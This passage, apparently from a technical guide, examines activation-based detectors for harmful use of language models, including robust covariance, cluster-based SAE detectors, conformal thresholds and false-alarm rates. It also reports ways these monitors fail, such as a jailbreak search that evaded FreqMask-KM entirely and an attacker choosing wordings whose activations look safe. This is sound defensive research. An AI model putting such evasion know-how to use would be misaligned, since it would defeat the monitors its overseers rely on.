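### What it does to a box

Heavy tails also raise the false positive rate of a box. With 100 Gaussian coordinates, limits at 3.9 standard deviations on each side give a false positive rate of 1%. If the activations follow the t distribution instead, the same box flags nearly 10% of them, and the limits must move out to about 6.6 standard deviations to bring the rate back to 1%.

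If the builder uses the lowest and highest training values as limits, the bound on false positives from the section on boxes still holds, but a single extreme value can stretch a side of the box. If 9,999 benign examples lie between −4 and 4 on some coordinate and one lies at 400, the box accepts every attack that moves that coordinate up to 400.

With heavy-tailed activations, a builder who collects ten times as many benign examples to reduce false positives also lets through much larger shifts. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 examples typically raises the highest value on a Gaussian coordinate from about 3.8 to 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. For the t distribution, the highest value, and therefore the limit, rises from 8.1 to about 13.

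### Trimming and robust covariance

One remedy for boxes is to set the limits at quantiles, such as the 0.1% and 99.9% points of each coordinate. For the t distribution, the upper limit is then about 4.6 standard deviations, and it stays there as more examples are added. However, the box excludes 0.2% of benign activations on each coordinate, which could total 20% over 100 coordinates. Zhong and Raghunathan's false positives rose ninefold when they trimmed their intervals by this amount.

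For ellipsoids, a robust covariance estimate limits the influence of extreme examples. The four benign activations from the earlier worked example, (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3), put (2, 2) at distance 1 and (2, −2) at distance 2. Without a robust estimate, adding one stray example at (50, −50) changes these distances to 1.22 and 0.40, so the detector ranks (2, −2) as more ordinary than (2, 2).

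The minimum covariance determinant method finds the h examples whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and so the most compact ellipsoid. If h is 4 here, leaving out the stray point gives a determinant of 16, while leaving out any other point gives more than 4,900. So the method discards the stray point and recovers the original distances. Trying every subset is impractical with many examples, so the standard algorithm starts from several small subsets and repeatedly refits to the h examples closest to the current fit.

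In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) say that h, the number of examples kept, is often set to 75% of the total, or to just over half for the greatest protection. With 1,000 examples and h at 750, up to 250 bad examples can't move the estimate arbitrarily far. But the discarded quarter may also include legitimate security work or conversations in rare languages, if these lie far from everyday use. A second version of the method discards individual coordinates instead of whole examples, which suits data where only a few entries are extreme.

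Zhang and colleagues used extensions of both versions to detect text written by language models, working from a separate encoder's representations of the text. On text from GPT-5.4, the version that discards whole examples had an AUROC of 0.969, and the best competing detector had 0.974. The competitors were other kinds of text detector, so the comparison doesn't show how much robustness helped. The group also projected the representations onto fewer dimensions first. As with an ordinary covariance matrix, each subset must have more examples than the representations have dimensions.

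Tyler's estimator, which the statistician David Tyler proposed in 1987, keeps every example but ignores how far out it is. For examples xᵢ measured from a known centre, it solves

Σ̂ = (d/n) ∑ᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ / (xᵢᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ xᵢ)

by starting from a guess and repeatedly recomputing the right-hand side. Dividing by the squared distance gives (50, −50) exactly the same influence as (1, −1). In the example, (2, −2) is then 1.55 times as far from the centre as (2, 2), compared with 2 times without the stray point. The estimator gives only the ellipsoid's shape, so the builder sets its size separately, and it too needs more examples than coordinates unless the builder adds shrinkage.

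Neither estimator solves the problem in the t example, because the covariance matrix there was already correct and the tail consisted of real benign activations. A better estimate of the shape does not move those activations, so the threshold that flags 1% of benign activations has to be just as far out.

### Dropping coordinates

If a few known coordinates contain most of the extreme values, the detector can ignore those coordinates. Massive activations occur in the same coordinates across inputs, so the builder has to identify the coordinates only once per model.

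The model itself depends on these coordinates. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest at the input to each full-attention layer, average accuracy fell by 22% to 64%. Macocco and colleagues found that zeroing the outlier dimensions in the last layer of a Qwen model lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.9% to 32.2%. A detector works on a copy of the activations, so dropping coordinates from the copy doesn't affect the model's answers. It harms the detector only if those coordinates help to distinguish attacks. In most of the models Macocco's group studied, the outlier dimensions mainly favoured common words such as "the", which suggests that a detector would lose little. However, it would miss any attack that moves only the dropped coordinates.

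### Normalising length

Another option is to divide every activation by its length before fitting the ellipsoid, so that (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested this on 44 image classifiers. In many of them, the lengths of the activations had heavy tails and varied much more than the fitted Gaussians predicted. Even images unlike the training data got low Mahalanobis scores if their activations were short, so the detector missed them.

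At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, normalising reduced the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. The improvement was largest where lengths varied a lot. For the SwinV2-B classifier, the miss rate fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Normalising helped on 41 of the 44 models, and two of the three exceptions already had well-behaved lengths. It also fixed failures on artificial images such as plain black squares. For one model, the ordinary detector failed 14 of 17 such tests by missing more than 10% of the images, while the normalised detector passed all 17.

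Dividing by length may not help as much on a language model, because the benefit depends on where the tail comes from. If some inputs scale the whole activation up or down, dividing by length cancels the scaling exactly. In the t example, only the deviation from the mean varies in size. If the mean is much longer than the deviations, all the activations have nearly the same length, so dividing by length leaves the tail almost unchanged. Subtracting the mean and whitening before dividing would remove the tail, but it would also put every activation at the same distance from the centre, so the ellipsoid could no longer rank them.

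A massive activation also interferes with normalising. Suppose one coordinate is 400 and the other 4,095 have magnitudes around 1. The vector's length is then about 405 instead of 64, so dividing by it makes the other coordinates six times smaller than they would otherwise be. It is better to drop the massive coordinates first.

Normalising an activation discards any evidence in its length. This may be a small loss, because in the common design that Sun and colleagues describe, each block also divides its input by the input's length before using it. However, the length still affects how much each block's output can change the direction of the residual stream.

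### Scoring only the angle

LatentBiopsy, the detector by Llorente-Saguer from the previous section, also discards length. It uses only a last-token activation's angle to c, the first principal component of the safe prompts:

θ(x) = arccos(x·c/‖x‖)

It then fits a Gaussian to the safe prompts' angles and scores a new prompt by how many standard deviations its angle is from their mean, in either direction. Both directions matter because harmful prompts had larger angles than safe ones in Qwen3.5-0.8B (about 1.8 radians against 1.2) but smaller ones in Qwen2.5-0.5B (about 1.3 against 1.8).

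The detector would work less well in practice than its AUROC of about 0.95 suggests. In the original Qwen3.5-0.8B, the average harmful prompt lay 2.4 standard deviations from the safe mean. If the safe angles were Gaussian, a 1% false positive rate would require a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the detector would catch only about 2% to 26% of harmful prompts, depending on the version of the model.

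The safe angles also seem to have heavier tails than a Gaussian. If they were Gaussian, the AUROC would be about 0.98 or higher in every version, but the reported figures are lower. They imply that two to four times as many safe prompts as expected lay further out than the harmful ones. Discarding length did not remove the tail, and a threshold that really flagged only 1% of safe prompts would probably catch even fewer attacks.

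It isn't clear that measuring the angle to the principal component is the best choice, since the angle to the average safe activation worked slightly better in two of the six versions. Llorente-Saguer chose the layer using the same harmful prompts used to measure performance, although AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. The study didn't include models from any other developer or prompts written to evade the detector. An attacker with access to the activations could look for a wording whose angle falls near the safe average.

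## Activations in several clusters

An ellipsoid has one centre, so it suits a class whose activations form a single group. But benign use includes poems, tax questions and Python code, and dangerous use includes ransomware and pathogen design. Either class may form several groups with empty space between them.

### The gap between two clusters

Suppose benign activations have one coordinate and form two equal clusters, centred at −6 and +6, each with a variance of 1. The pooled mean is 0 and the pooled variance is 1 + 6² = 37, so the pooled standard deviation is about 6.1. An activation at 0 is six cluster standard deviations from either centre, and benign activations almost never land there. Yet its Mahalanobis distance is 0, the lowest possible, so the detector treats it as more typical than an ordinary benign activation at 6, which has a distance of 0.99.

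Changing the threshold doesn't help. To flag only 1% of benign activations, the accepted region has to run from −8.3 to 8.3, which includes the gap. Any convex region that contains both clusters, such as a box, ball or half-space, also contains the gap, because a convex region contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Accepting only activations in two separate intervals, from −8.6 to −3.4 and from 3.4 to 8.6, also flags 1% of benign activations but leaves the gap out.

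If the boundary encloses benign use, a single interval misses attacks that fall in the gap between clusters. It misses practically all attacks centred at 0 with a variance of 1, while two separate intervals catch 99.9% of them. If the boundary encloses dangerous use, a single interval falsely flags benign use in the gap. For example, if ransomware requests lie around −6, password theft around +6, and harmless questions from system administrators around 0, a single interval around the attacks flags nearly all the questions, while two intervals flag fewer than 0.1%.

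In high dimension, a detector needs a way to ignore most of the coordinates as well as separate the clusters. Suppose we add 19 coordinates on which benign activations and attacks both vary around 0 with a variance of 1. At a 1% false positive rate, two balls, one around each cluster, catch about 85% of the attacks in the gap between the clusters, while a pooled ellipsoid catches fewer than 1%. With 4,095 extra coordinates instead of 19, the two balls catch only 2%, because the variation in those coordinates hides the gap.

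### The shape of harmful activations

Several studies have found that a single direction separates harmful from harmless text. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) reports such a direction at one well-chosen layer, in tests across fields including law, finance and cybersecurity. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between last-token activations and a learned harm direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. For harmful prompts, the similarity was near zero in the first eight or so layers, rose steadily through the middle layers and ended above about 0.4. For benign prompts, it averaged about zero throughout. Three other model families showed the same pattern.

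Harmful activations can form several clusters even when a single direction separates them from safe ones, because two distant groups of attacks can lie on the same side of a plane. Similar angles don't rule out several clusters either. Llorente-Saguer found that harmful prompts' angles to the main axis of benign variation had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 radians, compared with 0.27 for safe prompts. But the angle describes an activation's position relative to just one axis in a space of about 1,000 dimensions, so prompts with the same angle could still lie in many separate places around that axis.

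The evidence is mixed on whether different harms share a direction. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, probe directions for different kinds of harm lay mostly within a few dimensions, and steering a model along the dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) examined attacks spread over several messages. Directions learned from one attack method transferred moderately well to others, but directions from different methods had fairly low cosine similarity, and the paper concludes that these attacks use several directions.

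Refusals also vary in direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 between their directions, or angles of about 53 to 66 degrees. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found cones of directions that control refusal. However, a model's refusal and its representation of harm are at least partly separate. Removing the refusal direction from models' weights changed the AUROC of Llorente-Saguer's detector by less than 0.005.

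A polytope, a region with flat sides, allows for several directions at once. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, defined the safe region as

S = {z : φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for k = 1, …, K}

Here z is a learned re-encoding of the activation, and φₖ and ξₖ give the direction and position of the k-th plane. The detector flags an activation that lies beyond any of the K planes, so each plane can detect a different kind of harm. The planes specialised even though the training texts were labelled only as safe or unsafe. On text about child abuse, one plane responded mainly to kidnapping, another to sexual content and a third to bullying.

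The extra planes improved detection only modestly. On BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm, accuracy for Ministral-8B rose from 76.8% with one plane to 82.5% with 40. In a separate test on attack data, the polytope scored 91.2% on Llama2-7B, while a small neural network of the same size, which can form curved boundaries, scored 97.3%. The network also scored 2 to 4 points higher than the polytope on two other models.

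Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, fitted a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category, using SAE features. They report that two planes were best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies of about 95% to 99% across the categories tested. But they chose the number of planes using the silhouette score, a clustering measure that is undefined for a single cluster, so the method could not choose fewer than two. One plane might have worked as well.

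The same group replaced each plane with a cone, which contains every point within a certain angle of an axis. With 36 shapes covering all 14 categories, accuracy was 94.0% for planes, 95.0% for cylinders and 95.6% for cones. Shape may not explain this small gain, since the group attributes the planes' lower score to a difference in scaling. Nine of the 36 cones also opened to 90 degrees during training, which made them half-spaces.

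There is better evidence that activations from ordinary text form many groups. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussians to 100 million activations from each layer they studied in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some Gaussians covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts, while others covered a theme, such as films. Several neighbouring Gaussians together covered a broad concept such as emotions, much as flat tiles can cover a curved surface.

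The paper didn't test detection, but its findings affect how to draw a boundary around benign use. A single plane may separate labelled harmful text from benign text fairly well, but a single ellipsoid around all benign text has to include the gaps between its clusters. Some of those clusters may also reflect a text's last word more than its purpose.

### Two detectors built from clusters

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) built detectors that divide benign use into clusters and ignore most SAE features. A typical activation has only about 50 to 230 of an SAE's 16,384 features active, and similar activations tend to share them. A cluster of similar activations should therefore vary along relatively few features, a property the group calls local sparsity.

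The group tested six models, from Qwen2-1.5B to Gemma 4 26B. For each one, it collected about 206,000 safe examples from mathematics, coding, exam and instruction datasets, the harmless parts of two safety datasets, and the model's own refusals of attacks. It used 80% of these for fitting and the rest for testing. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples per model were harmful requests from BeaverTails, hateful text from ToxiGen, and adversarial attacks from HarmBench.

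All the detectors use the activation at the last token of the model's response, so they can classify a response only once it is complete. Refusals of HarmBench attacks count as safe, so the detectors may also partly be detecting refusal.

The simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Convert every safe activation into SAE features.
2. Use k-means to divide the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters, and store each cluster's average, or centroid.
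3. Count how often each feature is active across all the safe examples, and keep the most common 25 to 400. This list is the mask, and every cluster uses the same one.
4. For a new activation, find the nearest centroid using all the features.
5. Add up the absolute differences from that centroid on the features in the mask, and flag the activation if the total is above the threshold.

LearnedMask-LoRA gives each cluster its own mask and scores an activation by how badly the SAE reconstructs it:

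1. Compute the SAE features and form the clusters as before.
2. For each cluster, learn a mask that lets the SAE reconstruct the cluster's activations from as few features as possible.
3. Fit a small correction to the SAE's weights for each cluster, again to improve reconstruction.
4. For a new activation, find the nearest centroid and reconstruct the activation with that cluster's mask and correction.
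5. Measure the length of the reconstruction error, and flag the activation if it is above the threshold.

The correction in step 3 raised AUROC by 0.096 on LLaMA3-8B but lowered it by 0.101 on GPT-oss-20B. The group left it out for GPT-oss and Qwen2-1.5B, the two models where it made detection worse.

### How the one-class methods compare

Chen and colleagues also fitted five established one-class methods to the raw activations, including CVDD, a version of Deep SVDD with several centres. For reference, they trained a linear probe on labelled safe and unsafe examples. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

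| Method | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives | Lowest and highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 0.62 | 0.45–0.72 |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 0.47 | 0.26–0.68 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 0.61 | 0.38–0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 0.48 | 0.41–0.64 |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 0.44 | 0.19–0.69 |
| CVDD | 0.692 | 0.38 | 0.35–0.43 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.491 | 0.06 | 0.02–0.12 |
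| Trained probe, for reference | 0.986 | 0.94 | 0.91–0.96 |

The top four one-class methods are within 0.016 of one another in AUROC, and their order changes from model to model. On GPT-oss, the Gaussian mixture scored 0.925 and Mahalanobis distance 0.843. On Ministral-8B, Mahalanobis distance scored higher, with 0.892 compared to 0.881 for the mixture. FreqMask-KM has a slightly higher average AUROC than Mahalanobis distance but no advantage in recall. All the one-class methods did worse on Qwen2-1.5B, with AUROCs below 0.80.

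Deep SVDD averaged slightly below chance and scored below 0.4 on two models, where unsafe examples were usually closer to its centre than safe ones.

These comparisons also depended on unsafe examples, because the group chose each method's settings by AUROC. The settings matter much more for the clustered methods than for Mahalanobis distance, which used the same regularisation on every model. An operator without examples of known attacks couldn't tune a detector this way and might get much worse results.

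Small changes to the layer or the SAE's training can greatly reduce detection performance. Moving FreqMask-KM from layer 25 to layer 24 of LLaMA3-8B, with a new SAE but the same settings, lowered its AUROC on HarmBench from 0.956 to 0.799. On Gemma 4, training the SAE for 20 epochs instead of 10 lowered the three-category average from 0.856 to 0.627.

The AUROC figures also don't show how well the detector works against a deliberate attacker. The group ran a jailbreak method that searches for prompts the model won't refuse. It succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful tasks on LLaMA3-8B and 47 of 50 on Qwen2-1.5B, and FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, even though the method wasn't designed to lower the detector's score.

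### Whether local structure is essential

Chen and colleagues argue that any successful one-class method must exploit local sparsity, by design or implicitly. We can check this by comparing versions of FreqMask-KM that use different masks, again averaging the results over the five larger models.

| Mask | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One mask for all clusters | 0.904 |
| No mask, best cluster count for each model | 0.860 |
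| Separate mask of the most common features in each cluster | 0.790 |

Using a global mask improved AUROC on average, but nearly all the gain came from GPT-oss (0.119) and Gemma 4 (0.090). On the other three models it added at most 0.010. Choosing the most common features separately for each cluster did worse than using no mask, even though this method follows most directly from the idea of local sparsity.

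A possible reason is that a cluster's own mask leaves out features that are common elsewhere but rare in that cluster. One of these features firing may be the clearest sign that an activation doesn't belong to the cluster, but the detector doesn't use it.

The strong baselines are further evidence against the claim that the detector needs a sparse set of features for each cluster. Mahalanobis distance uses one ellipsoid, with no SAE or clusters, and comes within 0.016 of the best method. The Gaussian mixture matches FreqMask-KM using 10 to 100 Gaussians on the raw activations, with no mask. Its results support the idea that several clusters can help, especially on GPT-oss. Calling its success an implicit use of local sparsity makes the claim hard to test.

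The best evidence for local masks is that LearnedMask-LoRA had the highest average AUROC. But it also uses a different score from FreqMask-KM, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the masks.

Another result suggests that safe and unsafe examples differ mainly in how strongly features fire. Within a typical cluster, the global-mask features active in most safe examples were almost the same as those active in most unsafe ones, with a median overlap of at least 94% in every model. A detector that recorded only which of these features were active would therefore miss much of the difference.

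### Effective dimension and the theorem

Chen and colleagues measured effective dimension as the number of principal components that account for 90% of the variance. They compared all the SAE features, the features in the global mask, and the most common features within each cluster.

| Model | All features | Global mask | Within a cluster (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 72 | 51 | 22 |
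| Qwen3-8B | 43 | 41 | 20 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 78 | 18 | 17.5 |

Clusters in Qwen2-1.5B and Ministral-8B had median effective dimensions of 36 and 40.5. The effective dimension of the full set of features is already far below 16,384, and clustering reduces it by about half or more. Like other measures based on variance, effective dimension doesn't show whether attacks differ from benign use along the same components.

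The group also proved a theorem about FreqMask-KM. It compares the fitted detector with an ideal version of the same detector, built from unlimited safe data and using the same threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of safe activations on which the two disagree is at most

η + L[ρ + √(2s/(nπ)) × (v + B√(2 log(4K/δ)))]

Here n is the number of safe examples, K is the number of clusters and π is the share of activations in the smallest one. The largest number of masked features that vary within any cluster is s. The typical distance from a centroid is at most v, and the greatest is at most B. L limits how many safe scores lie close to the threshold. The share of new safe activations assigned to the wrong cluster is η, and the error that wrong assignments cause in the centroids is ρ.

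In plain words, if the clustering is accurate, the number of examples needed depends mainly on how many features vary within a cluster, and hardly at all on how many the SAE has. The total number of features enters only when the detector chooses its mask, which requires

n ≥ 8 log(4d/δ)/γ²

where d is the number of SAE features and γ is the gap in frequency between the last feature in the mask and the first one left out. Doubling d from 16,384 raises this requirement by only about 5% when δ is 0.05.

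The frequency gap is a much stricter condition. With the roughly 165,000 examples used for fitting, γ has to be at least 2.6 percentage points. For a mask of 400 features, if the 400th most common feature fired in 10% of safe examples, the 401st could fire in no more than 7.4%. A gap that large seems unlikely with thousands of features to rank.

The theorem also requires an SAE fitted on separate data, but the group appears to have trained each SAE on the same pool of safe examples as the detector. The group doesn't claim that the clustering errors η and ρ shrink as n grows, and they may not. Above all, the bound covers only safe activations. The ideal detector could miss most attacks, and a fitted detector that matched it would miss them too.

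### How many clusters to use

If there are too few clusters, each one still contains gaps between different kinds of benign use, but adding clusters leaves fewer examples in each. Dividing 165,000 examples equally gives 3,300 per cluster with 50 clusters, but only 330 with 500. The theorem's sampling error in the centroids is about three times as large with 500 clusters as with 50.

The next table gives FreqMask-KM's AUROC for different numbers of clusters, with each model's mask size held fixed.

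| Clusters | Gemma 4 | GPT-oss | LLaMA3 | Ministral | Qwen2 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.841 | 0.927 | 0.884 | 0.879 | 0.745 | 0.880 |
| 25 | 0.841 | 0.926 | 0.916 | 0.767 | 0.770 | 0.903 |
| 50 | 0.856 | 0.900 | 0.933 | 0.914 | 0.729 | 0.848 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.875 | 0.936 | 0.768 | 0.745 | 0.914 |
| 200 | 0.802 | 0.835 | 0.898 | 0.774 | 0.762 | 0.885 |
| 500 | 0.783 | 0.832 | 0.876 | 0.768 | 0.720 | 0.880 |

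Using 500 clusters was worst or close to worst for every model, but the best number ranged from 10 to 100 depending on the model. Ministral is especially sensitive to the number, with an AUROC of 0.914 for 50 clusters but only about 0.77 for 25 or 100, and Chen and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. A builder with only safe examples couldn't detect such a drop. Even a few known attacks would help in choosing the number, and a builder without any could at least check whether detectors with similar numbers of clusters flag the same conversations.

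Fitting a more complicated shape to each cluster takes more examples. With a mask of 400 features, one cluster's covariance matrix has 80,200 free entries. Replacing FreqMask-KM's sum of differences with a Mahalanobis distance in each cluster lowered AUROC from 0.937 to 0.848 on LLaMA3-8B and from 0.915 to 0.770 on Qwen3-8B. Those figures use the best of three regularisation strengths, and the weakest gave lower AUROCs.

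Each Gaussian in Shafran and colleagues' mixtures has its own mean and 10 directions of variation, and all of them share one estimate of the remaining noise. With 4,096 coordinates, this takes about 45,000 numbers per cluster, compared with 8.4 million for a full covariance matrix.

### When new kinds of benign use appear

Every benign test example in the main comparison came from the same sources as the fitting data. Chen and colleagues then added two unfamiliar but harmless sources: 10,042 sentence-completion questions from HellaSwag and 43,835 conversations from a dataset of helpful chat. FreqMask-KM's AUROC on the combined test fell to between 0.27 and 0.75, depending on the model. On four of the six models it was close to chance or below, because much of the new benign text scored as more unusual than the attacks.

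At the threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe examples, the detector flagged 12% to 92% of the new benign text and caught at most 30% of the unsafe examples. Recall was higher in the main comparison, which used the same threshold. Poor recall on a large harm category may explain some of the difference, because this test pools the three categories while the main comparison weights them equally.

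The group corrected much of this with a small labelled sample. The sample contained 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100), 1% of the new benign examples (about 540) and half of the safe test examples from familiar sources. For each cluster c, it replaced the score s(x) with

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

and fitted a_c and b_c by logistic regression. Clusters with few labelled examples stay close to the values fitted to all clusters together.

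The adjustment has to differ between clusters because applying the same positive a and the same b everywhere would leave the ranking of activations, and therefore AUROC, unchanged. It also has to differ because the clusters' scores have different scales. On LLaMA3-8B, the threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples overall flagged none in 71 of 98 clusters and more than half in seven others.

After calibration, FreqMask-KM's AUROC was between 0.962 and 0.986, and LearnedMask-LoRA's was between 0.976 and 0.990. The two detectors flagged at most 4.1% of the new benign text at the 5% threshold. Calibration worked well because attacks and new benign text mostly fell into different clusters. In each model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe examples, and one to three other clusters contained half of the new benign ones. Logistic regression could therefore raise the scores in the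 first group of clusters and lower them in the second.

However, the calibrated detector learns from labelled attacks, so it is no longer a one-class detector. A supervised probe scored between 0.953 and 0.981 in the same test. The new benign test examples came from the same two sources as the calibration sample, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a third source. If users start asking about an unfamiliar subject and their requests fall into clusters that contain mostly attacks, calibration could make the false positives worse until someone labels examples of the new use. A few labels may be enough, since FreqMask-KM's AUROC rose to between 0.73 and 0.89 with about ten examples each of attacks and new benign text.

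## Setting the threshold and controlling false alarms

Ranking the scores of real benign interactions is a more reliable way to set a threshold than using a formula, because it requires no assumption about how the activations are distributed. In the heavy-tailed example, a threshold calculated for Gaussian activations flagged 18% of benign activations instead of the intended 1%.

### Ranking a calibration set

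The procedure works with any score:

1. Fit the detector, settle its layer, pooling rule and other settings, and then leave it unchanged.
2. Score n benign interactions that played no part in the first step. These are the calibration set.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Multiply the target false positive rate α by n + 1 and round down to get k. The k-th highest score is the threshold.

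With 999 examples and a target of 1%, k is 10. A new benign interaction from the same source is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks in the combined list. The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top ten, so the probability of a false alarm is 1%, and ties can only lower it.

This is a conformal guarantee. Papers usually express it with a p-value, as Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, do. When higher scores are more suspicious, the p-value is

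p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as f(x)) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags x when p(x) ≤ α.

The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines this to mean that reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but independence isn't necessary. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable even though each card changes the odds for the next.

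Conversations from spring and summer are not exchangeable if people's habits changed in between. The examples used to fit the detector tend to get lower scores than new examples, so those two sets of scores are not exchangeable either. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds that the scoring rule must not adapt to the calibration data. A builder who tries several layers and keeps the one with the lowest calibration scores therefore loses the guarantee.

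The guarantee covers only false positives. A detector that assigns random scores satisfies it too, and catches 1% of attacks.

### How far the true rate can stray

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets that the builder might have drawn. With one particular set, the true false positive rate is higher or lower, with a standard deviation of about

√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2))

according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). For 1,000 examples and a 1% target, this is 0.31 percentage points. About 7% of such calibration sets give a true rate above 1.5%.

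The relative error in the false-alarm rate depends on how many calibration examples score above the threshold. With about ten, the standard deviation is roughly a third of the target rate, and with 100 it is a tenth. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), 1,000 calibration examples in total are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a target of 10%, but not for the much lower rates a monitor needs.

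For a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, k is zero unless the builder has at least 9,999 examples. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score, so one strange conversation determines it. The standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate is then as large as the target, and one calibration set in 20 gives a rate above 0.03%. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the target takes about a million examples.

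A builder who wants the false-alarm limit to hold for most calibration sets, not just on average, can choose a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration examples, using the sixth-highest score instead of the tenth keeps the true false-alarm rate at or below 1% for more than 90% of calibration sets. This lowers the average rate to 0.6%, but it also lowers recall. Bates and colleagues construct adjusted p-values that give this kind of guarantee for every threshold at once, which requires a larger correction.

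### From tokens to sessions

A detector that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm in one session. If a session has 1,000 independent scores, each with a 0.001% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%.

Token scores are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If false alarms come in runs of ten tokens, a detector with the same false-alarm rate per token flags only about 0.1% of sessions. If all the scores in a session rise and fall together, it flags 0.001% of sessions. Correlation can't raise the share of sessions flagged above 1%, which is the sum of the false-alarm probabilities for each token.

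Token scores within a session are correlated, so a million tokens from 1,000 sessions contain far less information than a million independent examples. This makes a token-level threshold harder to estimate. It is simpler to record the highest score in each benign session and rank those scores. Each session then counts as one calibration example, so correlation within it no longer matters.

The calibration sessions must also be as long as real ones. At a false-alarm rate of 0.001% per token, a session of a million tokens produces ten false alarms on average. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, two probes that used maxima over all tokens flagged 1% to 2% of short harmless prompts, but 44% and 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens flagged 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long text.

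### Rare attacks

Suppose ten sessions in a million are dangerous, and the detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches nine dangerous sessions and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one alert in 1,100 is real. The next table keeps recall at 90%, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally lowers it.

| False positive rate | False alerts per million sessions | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
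|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | about half |

An operator can also limit the share of alerts that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of m sessions and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable share of false alerts. It then flags the k sessions with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure keeps the expected share of false alerts below q even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

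But this requires a large calibration set when attacks are rare. Flagging ten sessions in a million with q at 10% requires each of their p-values to be at most one in a million. With n benign sessions in the calibration set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the set needs about a million sessions.

### What a flag can trigger

If only one alert in 1,100 is real, a flag justifies a second, more compute-intensive check, but not closing an account. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, built to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange. When the score crosses a threshold, a separate language model reads the text and produces its own score, and the system uses a weighted sum of the two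 to decide whether to refuse.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second model, and the full system refused 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange. The group trained its probes on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens to limit the effect of stray tokens.

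Even a refusal rate of 0.05% amounts to 500 refusals per million exchanges. If only ten exchanges in a million were dangerous, at least 490 of those refusals would be mistaken. A refusal is a minor inconvenience for a harmless user, but a ban or a police report is serious, so a person should review the case first.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts in the example and only 1% of the false ones, about eight real alerts and 100 false ones remain, so about one in 13 is real. In practice, both checks may wrongly flag a security tester's exploit. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, which is a reason to combine different kinds of detector.

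The threshold should also depend on how serious each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimize a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question.

### When benign traffic changes

All these calculations assume that new benign traffic resembles the calibration set. When it doesn't, the false positive rate can far exceed its target, as TrajGuard's did on benign test data.

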